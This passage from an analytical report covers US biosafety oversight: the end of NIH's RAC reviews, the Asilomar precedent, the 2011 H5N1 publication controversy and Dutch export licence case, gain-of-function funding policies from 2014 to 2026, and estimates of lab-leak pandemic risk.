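The RAC moved on to reviewing trials of human gene transfer, in which doctors put new genetic material into patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same trials, and as the field grew, NIH came to see the RAC's reviews as duplication. NIH cut back the reviews in 2016. NIH (2018) then proposed to end them and to remove the RAC from the Guidelines, calling this "a rational next step". The change became final in April 2019.

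Hammond notes that many people who commented on the proposal wanted to keep the RAC, including the father of Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager who died in a gene therapy experiment. The successor committee, which first met in December 2019, advises on emerging technologies and does not review individual experiments. A local committee that is unsure about an unusual proposal can therefore no longer refer it to a national body that deliberates in public. Hammond is a committed critic of the system, but this still seems a loss. The FDA's work might replace the RAC's reviews of gene therapy, but it does not cover laboratory experiments that don't involve patients.

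### Arguments over Asilomar as a model

Scientists who face a new technology often call for "another Asilomar". They have in mind a field that noticed a possible danger early, paused voluntarily, and resumed under rules that it later relaxed in an orderly way. Hammond quotes Al Gore, who wrote in 1985 that the Asilomar guidelines had "played a crucial role in the development of biotechnology" and credited the RAC with increasing public confidence. No known epidemic has come from a recombinant organism that escaped from a laboratory.

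Despite that record, American institutions reported 128 containment breaches involving recombinant DNA to NIH between 2004 and 2017, according to a count by Lynn Klotz that Hammond cites. The record fits two explanations equally well, that the precautions worked or that there was little to guard against. James Watson, another signatory of the 1974 letter, soon took the second view and came to regard the pause as a mistake.

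Watson was probably right about the risk of most of the experiments, since NIH relaxed the rules and no disaster followed. But nobody had that evidence in 1974, and much of it came from research that the controversy prompted. The formal seven-month pause seems reasonable given that nobody could yet estimate the danger, although the strict rules in the years after 1976 were a much greater burden. We can also conclude less from this record about toxin genes and highly dangerous pathogens, because researchers working on them remained under tight restrictions.

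Other critics object to who made the decisions. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as "an elite group", and most of them wanted to use the technique. They discussed how to do the research safely, but spent little time on whether some of it should be done at all or who should decide. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Omitting weapons looks serious in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and containment rules do not stop people who intend to release an organism.

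The narrow agenda probably helped the meeting succeed, though. The participants had less than four days, and even laboratory safety divided them sharply. They could settle containment with technical arguments about bacteria and air filters, but weapons would have involved governments, which had sent nobody with the authority to make agreements. The complaint about representation is stronger, because Cambridge's residents showed that outsiders could learn the subject and decide sensibly. In 1978 the US government added more members of the public to the RAC.

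In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary, with an agenda that addressed many of these criticisms. Ethicists, social scientists, security specialists and students joined the biologists. They discussed weapons, the use of AI in biology, the release of engineered organisms, and synthetic cells, including the possibility of mirror life. Groups of participants issued appeals on particular subjects, but the meeting produced nothing comparable to the 1975 containment scheme. Biology has become far larger and more commercial since then, so no single meeting could now represent everyone able to do the work.

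### The draft policy of August 2026

The Guidelines still apply only to recombinant and synthetic genetic material. They may therefore not cover a laboratory that grows a dangerous natural virus, even though they cover one that makes a harmless change to a harmless bacterium. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, sets out a draft biosafety policy that would replace the Guidelines and end this inconsistency. It would cover biomedical laboratory research with toxins, prions (the misfolded proteins behind some fatal brain diseases), any pathogen that causes human disease, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. A separate policy of July 2026 covers the most dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

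The draft would apply to all such research at any institution that receives any NIH funding, even if a private donor pays for the project. The Guidelines already cover privately funded recombinant work at institutions that take NIH money for research of that kind, and the draft would extend this approach to every biohazard. A company with no NIH money would still not be covered, as in 1976, and NIH asked commenters how it might encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

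Under the draft, oversight would vary with the risk. A single member of the local committee could approve some low-risk work, which the current Guidelines do not allow, and the full committee would review most of the rest. NIH would have to approve work with new agents that have no established containment level, and the first request to use weaker containment with the two most dangerous groups of pathogens. The draft would loosen the rules on lowering containment, since local committees now need NIH's permission to do so for any project (NIH, 2026).

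The proposal would tighten the rules elsewhere. Institutions could not begin covered research until NIH had approved their written assurance, which would be valid for up to four years. They would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours, send a full report within 30 days, and post incident reports on a public website. They could also report near misses in confidence to a new data centre, and NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement unless someone caught an infection or an organism escaped into the environment.

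These changes address some of Hammond's complaints. Neighbours and journalists can already see whether a local committee is meeting, because institutions must post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The draft would also let them read about accidents, and would let NIH restrict an institution's assurance without cancelling its grants. But NIH would remain both funder and overseer, and no public national committee like the RAC would decide difficult cases.

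NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026) records that, before the draft appeared, some campus safety specialists warned that smaller institutions would struggle with a wider scope and suggested that a share of grant money should pay for biosafety. Microbiologists disagreed about whether local committees should oversee plant research. In NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), some said it was outside the committees' proper scope, while others feared a gap in oversight where the Department of Agriculture requires no permit. NIH left genetically modified plants out of the draft, which may open that gap.

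Comments closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) had scheduled the final policy for that autumn, but NIH had apparently not published it by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so June 2027 at the earliest, and the Guidelines remain in force until then.

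## The 2011 bird flu papers and the attempt to limit what was published

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and seldom spreads between them. By early 2012, about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, though the true death rate is probably lower because mild cases often go undetected. Health officials feared that the virus might evolve to spread easily among people, but nobody knew whether it could.

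In 2011 two NIH-funded groups found signs that bird flu could become able to spread through the air between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made altered viruses that spread this way between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Neither group set out to measure how contagious or deadly such a virus would be in people. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most such research is routine and harmless, but some makes pathogens more dangerous.

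Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he told the audience that someone had convinced him "to do something really, really stupid". The speech drew the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and America.

### From redaction to full publication

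Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The editors of *Science* alerted NIH, which in October asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal power over publication. In 2005 the board had supported publishing two papers on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic.

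This time the board unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, including one in which the board's members called the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude" and described their advice as unprecedented in the life sciences. The US health department passed the advice on in December 2011 as a non-binding request and promised to find a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

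In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. WHO's report records only a "preference" for full publication, on public health grounds, though some news reports described a consensus. Before publication, participants wanted officials to explain the research to the public and review its safety. The group was hardly neutral, as its participants included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of their American funder, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

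The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Its members questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the split vote. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States withheld useful findings. The minority thought Fouchier's data suggested that his virus combined both properties, and that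 the information would help someone misuse it soon. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains. They also doubted that health agencies could use either paper soon.

In its written reasons, the board emphasised new information, but its options had also changed. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, recalled in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that by March redaction was no longer possible, so the members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Francis Collins, the head of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research, argued for publication. Imperiale found the public health argument convincing but left exhausted, wondering "what if something bad does happen?" The funders' role in the meeting raises the same conflict of interest that Hammond saw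 in NIH's oversight of recombinant DNA.

The US government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after a separate dispute with the Dutch government.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

Redaction depended on managed access, a system for giving the missing details only to those who needed them, such as laboratories that monitor flu in poultry. No such system existed, and the participants in Geneva saw no way to build one quickly. Someone would have had to choose the recipients, keep the details secure and accept liability for leaks. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, so no single authority was able and willing to decide.

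The number of recipients was another problem. Enemark (2017) reports in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that Fouchier thought he could have shared his findings with more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, and the epidemiologist Donald Henderson wanted to limit the findings to a small group already working within WHO's flu network. A thousand experts in dozens of countries probably could not have kept the findings secret for long. A small group might have, but it would have left out many of the people publication was supposed to help.

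American law also left little room for a compromise. Under a 1985 presidential directive, researchers could publish fundamental research freely unless the government classified it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes classification as impractical here because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export law was the main alternative, but it would have made sharing harder. Orr explains in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* that most published life science research needs no US export licence. But withheld details might lose that exemption, so an American scientist could have needed a licence to email them to a flu laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt.

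Besides, many people already knew the results. Fouchier had presented his first findings in Malta, and editors, board members and WHO's guests had since read the manuscripts. The techniques were not new, so participants in Geneva thought a competent scientist could work out what the authors had removed. The dispute also drew attention to the papers. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes a New York Times editorial that warned of "an engineered doomsday".

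Most of these problems arose because the security review came after the experiments. NIH had agreed to fund Fouchier's project four or five years earlier, and he had satisfied the Dutch and American safety rules. He had also advised on the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped to develop the code, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had used it when starting the project and believed his work complied. Van der Bruggen saw no contradiction, because the code was meant to make scientists think and did not specify which experiments were acceptable. The board wanted reviewers to identify such research early, and by March 2012 the US government had a policy of reviewing projects it funded on certain dangerous pathogens.

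### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) recounts that officials could find only one legal way to control the paper, which was to require an export licence. European Union rules restrict exports of technology related to dangerous pathogens, including highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses, and emailing technical information to someone outside the EU counts as an export. The government therefore told Fouchier that he needed permission to send his manuscript to *Science*, which is based in the United States. The maximum penalty for deliberately ignoring the rule was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

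Fouchier said he would "never apply" for a permit to publish a scientific paper, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Within days he applied under protest, and the government granted the permit on 27 April 2012. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (Bleker, 2012), the responsible minister cited the American board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to accept it.

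Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. The rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information already "in the public domain", and his lawyer argued that both exemptions applied. The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. It ruled that Fouchier had pursued a practical goal, creating an airborne virus, and had gone beyond published methods. It also ruled that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic, since that would undermine controls on biological weapons.

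The Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled this decision on 18 June 2015 (the date in the judgment, as cited in Kanetake's *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*), but did not rule on whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The court held that he had suffered no damage, because he had applied for a licence and received it, and that the lower court should not have heard the case. A scientist who wants a ruling on that question would apparently have to challenge the requirement before applying, or be refused a licence and sue.

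Enemark calls this uncertainty highly unsatisfactory, given the penalties. He also notes that the distinction between basic and applied research gives scientists an incentive to call their work applied when they want a grant and basic when they want to avoid export controls. Van der Bruggen saw something similar in Fouchier, who defended his work as fundamental research but at other times described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

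Under the licence, the Dutch government could only allow full publication or forbid it. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete findings to named recipients. The journal would still review the paper for quality but would not publish it. This would limit the number of readers, but recipients could forward the file. Enemark would also share the findings with every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, to avoid suspicion of secret weapons work. Sharing the findings with all these countries seems a serious weakness if the worry is that a government might misuse them.

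### The moratorium of 2012

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still on hold, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. They would stop experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, as well as work with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued. NIH and other American agencies also agreed to observe the pause.

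The pause lasted a year, partly because the participants in Geneva wanted it to continue until authorities had settled the conditions for safe work. Agreement was feasible because the field was small. Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest gain-of-function research. The pause also disrupted Fouchier and Kawaoka's work less than it might have, since they already had their main results.

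Members of the NSABB had called for "another Asilomar-type moment". The comparison makes the 2012 pause sound more cautious than it was. Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists to wait before doing the experiments that worried them, whereas the flu researchers stopped only after two groups had made the viruses. Their pause could delay follow-up work, but it came too late to prevent the original danger.

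The pause gave governments some time. The US health department held a meeting on funding rules in December 2012 and published criteria in February 2013 for deciding which H5N1 experiments to support. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers had already ended the pause in January. The pause also did not settle the underlying dispute. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research, and in October 2014 the US government imposed a funding pause of its own.

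### The case for publishing and the case for withholding

Supporters of publication argued mainly that it would improve surveillance. If laboratories knew which genetic changes to look for, they might recognise a dangerous strain in poultry before it spread among people. Authorities could then try to eradicate it, and Fouchier argued that even if they failed, they would gain months to test vaccines and drugs. Countries that supply virus samples to foreign laboratories also expect useful findings in return. WHO had just spent several years negotiating an agreement on this exchange, and withholding the results might have damaged it.

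Paul Keim, the board's chairman, doubted that health agencies could spot an emerging strain in time or that the available vaccines and drugs could stop it. Natural viruses might also evolve differently from those in the laboratory. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told Undark that in another flu virus, a change that had weakened the virus in laboratory tests later gave it an advantage in nature.

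Kawaoka argues that the research had a practical benefit because it showed that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. That is a good reason to announce the result, but a redacted paper would have announced it too. The case for publishing the details rests on surveillance and vaccine design. But laboratories watching for a dangerous strain need much the same genetic information as someone trying to make one, so an editor can't remove the hazard without also removing the benefit.

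Fouchier responded to fears of terrorism by saying that people with bad intentions could already find the methods in print. Enemark makes a good counterargument that a paper gathers and explains scattered information, which greatly reduces the time and skill a reader needs. But written instructions may still not be enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on weapons programmes suggests that success also depends on management and teamwork, which are hard to pass on. The readers most likely to benefit from a full account would therefore be trained virologists with a working laboratory. Few terrorists fit that description, although staff at some government laboratories do.

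Other scientists also need the methods to check a result, but each successful check of these experiments creates the virus again, perhaps in a less careful laboratory. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated that the chance of at least one accidental infection could approach 20% over ten years of such research. Some virologists replied that Lipsitch and Galvani had misread the data on past infections.

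Publishing was probably the right decision by March 2012, mainly because redaction could no longer keep much secret. The evidence that the details would improve surveillance was weaker than supporters of publication suggested. The risk of accidents bears on whether anyone should do these experiments at all, which a board reviewing finished manuscripts could not decide.

### How often journals object

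The bird flu papers were an exception, because journals rarely find anything to worry about. In 2003 a group of 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected the results:

- The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 papers for extra security review, out of a sample of 16,000 submissions.
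- Nature Publishing Group identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason.

That is roughly one paper in 5,300 and one in 2,600, though both counts are well over a decade old. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have persuaded authors to remove or change details on several occasions, but there seems to be no reliable total. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* finds that editors and their advisers always decided to publish in the best-known disputes, including those over the 1918 flu virus and the synthesis of horsepox.

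The low counts might mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that journals are poor at noticing them. Rappert leans towards the second explanation. He finds the numbers remarkable because the US government had spent billions of dollars on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to raise concerns. He argues that the counts partly reflect how reviewers identify and weigh risks. Many journals had no procedure. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a survey of 155 journals in which only 7.7% had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years.

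In its policy of 20 July 2026 on high-risk biology, the United States Government (2026) advises journals to consider setting up review procedures for papers that may involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and says editors "could consider" reviewing them more strictly than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to declare this kind of research, federally funded authors must describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that their funder required. A project's safety plan may also include warning publishers before the authors submit a paper, which would give editors more time than they had in 2011.

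The advice does not bind journals, and the policy does not create a channel for sharing sensitive details with selected readers. Editors may care more about the lack of such a channel. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* during the dispute, said his journal favoured full publication because no mechanism existed to get the information to the scientists and health officials who needed it. A later survey of 127 editors in 27 countries, which Enemark cites, suggested that others would also be reluctant to withhold papers without a way to do this.

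## United States funding limits on gain-of-function research, 2014–2026

A funder can prevent a dispute like the one over the bird flu papers by declining to fund the experiment. Only a handful of American laboratories do the riskiest gain-of-function research, and NIH has historically funded it, so the US government can restrict most of this work without a new law. The government has changed its approach several times since 2014.

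| Date | Measure | Research covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Ended in 2017 |
| 2017 | Review by a health department panel | Work that might create or enhance a pandemic pathogen | The panel saw only a handful of projects |
| May 2024 | One policy for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens | A wider range of experiments | Never took effect |
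| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin | NIH suspended more than 40 awards |
| July 2026 | Ban, with review of uncertain cases | Any biological agent | Suspensions continue until agencies issue guidance and set up a review body |

### The 2014 pause

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had a series of embarrassing accidents. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with anthrax, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storeroom at NIH, and the CDC accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories don't make serious mistakes.

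That July about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Undark, some wanted a moratorium and others thought that was too hostile to research, so the group called for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. The virologist Vincent Racaniello and others published a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards. Hundreds of people signed each statement.

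In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* quotes NIH's argument that the studies it was pausing help to assess whether an emerging pathogen could cause a pandemic. The government wanted time to weigh the risks and benefits and write a lasting policy, which took three years.

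The pause halted some work that few people had worried about. NIH put a number of influenza projects on hold and later judged some of them low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to make a new virus. He suspects the reviewers misunderstood the project.

Universities also became more nervous. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. She told Undark that the university's safety officers wrongly believed the viruses fell under special regulations and brought police to her laboratory to confiscate them. The university says it followed proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids work that might cause such trouble, even if it matters for public health. A count of suspended grants would not include research that scientists avoid in this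 way.

Other critics think the pause was too weak. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, argues that NIH kept funding gain-of-function experiments with SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Scientists disagree about whether those experiments count as gain-of-function research. The argument became bitter after covid-19. Many experts accept that the pandemic might have started with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. A funding condition is hard to enforce when the funder and its critics disagree about which experiments it covers.

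### The 2017 panel and the 2024 policy

In 2017 the first Trump administration lifted the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to a health department panel whose members were anonymous. Britschgi reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer, so the panel could not correct an agency that referred too few. The low number of reviews is therefore as hard to interpret as the journals' low counts of dual-use papers.

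For applicants whom NIH did refer, the process could be very slow. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied to NIH in February 2022 to study naturally occurring mutations in the covid-19 virus. The team thought the special review was unnecessary because they planned to use a weakened virus, but NIH overruled them. The application had no template, and the team submitted its materials in January 2024, after more than a year of exchanges with officials and hundreds of hours of work. The panel rejected the project that July, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

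This is one rejected applicant's account. Michael Imperiale, the former NSABB member, looked at a description of the project and said he would need more information to judge whether it was research of concern, but he had no doubt that the review took too long.

The Biden administration tried to fix the system in May 2024 with a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pathogens. It would have sent more studies to special review, but fewer than a 2023 proposal that many scientists had opposed, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Funding agencies would still have decided which experiments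 needed the stricter review.

Universities spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### Executive Order 14292 and the tuberculosis grants

The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) records that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, and for new rules on screening DNA orders. Within two days, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June it announced it would terminate or suspend existing projects.

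By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. Twelve of these were on the list because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Treatment Action Group replied that most of the projects used standard techniques to study resistance that already exists in nature, and that some tried to weaken the bacterium.

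NIH said in a statement, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that it had asked staff at its infectious disease institute for every project that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, but the staff left out projects they judged did not meet it. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, called this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says his order added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had judged safe.

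People who wanted tighter limits disliked the list too. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, had called the order a "major step". But he told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the new definition and should have stopped, while almost no virus research appeared on the list. He accused the NIH staff who manage virology grants of deliberately failing to report it. Ebright was guessing at their motives, but he is right that the selection was odd. Half of the listed grants were for tuberculosis research, and it's hard to think of a view of the risk that would justify listing so many of them and so few virus grants. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so a laboratory leak would be unlikely to start a pandemic.

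The term "gain of function" is a poor way to identify dangerous experiments because it describes a very common technique. Gene Godbold and colleagues, whose review is the subject of the blog post *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), found that about 20,000 papers use the phrase in their title or abstract, but only 15 of them describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research.

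The White House was due to issue the replacement policy by 2 September 2025 and was more than ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Britschgi that officials were arguing about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. NIH let Nickels go in August 2025. It also dismissed Edward Hammond, another adviser, who had criticized its record on recombinant DNA. Hammond said he had already planned to resign.

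### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The policy of 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, where earlier versions had paused or reviewed it. In the United States Government text, a project must meet two tests to fall under the ban. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
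2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or a vaccine's effectiveness against it
3. making the agent resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. An information hazard can also count, so a project might meet this condition because of what it would reveal, even if nothing escaped from the laboratory.

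The second test excludes much research that the broad list of outcomes would otherwise cover. "Biological agent" means any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing, and there is no list of named pathogens. For example, microbiologists routinely make harmless laboratory bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. This could count as the third outcome, and it remains legal to fund only because nobody expects it to harm society.

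Research is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if it "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The policy defines potential roughly as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the eyes of relevant experts, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Scientists therefore have to sort their experiments into three levels of probability. An agency can fund work in the normal way if it is highly unlikely to produce a listed outcome. It can fund work with a non-trivial chance only after a single independent body has reviewed it, and it must refuse work with a substantial chance. The policy gives no numerical thresholds for these levels.

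It is also unclear how much a project's benefits count. The review body must make sure that a project does not fall in the banned category, which seems to depend only on risk. But applicants must submit a full assessment of risks and benefits, and reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh any contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm. A project with a substantial risk and a very large medical benefit could apparently be either banned or allowed.

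Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a biological agent, but a proposal to make it in a laboratory must go through the normal checks. The White House is to convene a group that will monitor how AI and biology interact.

Separate rules for work abroad bar agencies from funding life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern elsewhere outside the United States. For research in other countries, agencies must check that oversight meets American standards.

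### How a proposal would move through the system

Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund a study of why a vaccine works less well against newer strains of a respiratory virus. The lead scientist checks the plan against the seven outcomes and sees that one experiment might produce a strain the vaccine doesn't stop. She thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out, so she declares in writing that the project is a potential case.

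Before applying, the researcher and a local committee of at least five qualified members write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. A designated official at the university then certifies the whole application, under penalty of law. If NIH wants to fund the project, the team and the committee must prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiments so that they involve no dangerous gain-of-function research. The team might drop the worrying experiment, or find a way to answer the question without live virus.

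The independent body then reviews the file. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, security and law enforcement. Intelligence agencies can also contribute information. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days if practicable, or within 30 days in a declared emergency or a case critical to national security. If the body thinks the plan still carries a substantial risk, NIH should refuse funding. Otherwise NIH can award the grant with the safety plan as a condition.

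The local committee would check the project at least once a year. If an experiment unexpectedly seemed to produce one of the banned results, the team would have to stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

The 90-day target would have only partly helped the covid-19 researchers. The old panel took about six months to decide after receiving their materials, but the team had already spent almost two years reaching that stage. The 90 days also start only when the body receives the file, so the earlier stages could still take applicants a long time.

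If the scientist had declared that none of the outcomes applied, her proposal would normally have skipped the independent body. NIH would still have had to check her statement, and the body may audit up to 25% of such negative declarations each year. This improves on the 2017 system because the reviewers can now look for cases that the funder failed to refer. But even at the maximum rate, a single false declaration would have a 75% chance of avoiding an audit, and three would have a 58% chance of at least one being audited (1 − 0.75³). Every federal life-science proposal under consideration needs a declaration, so auditing close to a quarter of the negative ones would take a large staff.

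The penalties may matter more than the odds of an audit. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as the employer's. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A large research university has strong reason to be cautious when so much money depends on a judgement about one experiment.

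### Missed or unmet deadlines

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, counting from 20 July. (Another passage in the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 120.) It is unclear whether they met either deadline. The government must publish the names of the body's members, so outsiders should be able to tell when the body has been created.

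The dates matter most to the scientists whose grants NIH suspended in 2025, because NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. In early September, NIH still described the projects as paused. Any still paused in early December had been on hold for about 17 months, although NIH had called the pause temporary.

Universities must set up their local committees by 16 January 2027. One passage of the policy requires a committee at every institution that receives federal life-science funding, but another mentions only institutions that propose or support research the policy might cover. It is therefore unclear whether a small college that doesn't work with dangerous pathogens needs one.

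### How likely is a pandemic from a laboratory?

All these rules are based on the assumption that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Accidental infections do happen. In 2003 and 2004, six people caught the original SARS virus through incidents at three laboratories. The dispute is about how often infections would happen in the best laboratories and how likely an infection is to spread.

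Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, estimated the chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works with a dangerous, transmissible flu virus. Fouchier arrived at a far lower figure. The basic calculation is simple:

r = i × s

Here r is the chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year, i is the chance that someone there becomes infected, and s is the chance that the infection then spreads around the world.

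Lipsitch and Galvani estimated a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection in ten years of research, which gives a rough value for i. If ten laboratories did the work, a 20% chance would be about 0.22% per laboratory per year. Much less is known about s, so the next table uses three illustrative values. It also assumes that a pandemic would kill 10 million people.

| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic (s) | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year (r) | Expected deaths per laboratory per year |
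|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 4,500 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 45 million | 0.2 |

The research would need enormous benefits to justify it if the top row is correct, but it might be safer than many ordinary activities if the bottom row is.

Lipsitch and Inglesby based their infection rate on records from high-containment laboratories in general, and assumed that an altered virus might spread among people much as other flu viruses do. Fouchier replied that those records do not apply to his laboratory, where staff receive a bird flu vaccine, have access to antiviral drugs and would isolate after an exposure. He also doubted that a virus that spreads between ferrets would necessarily spread between people.

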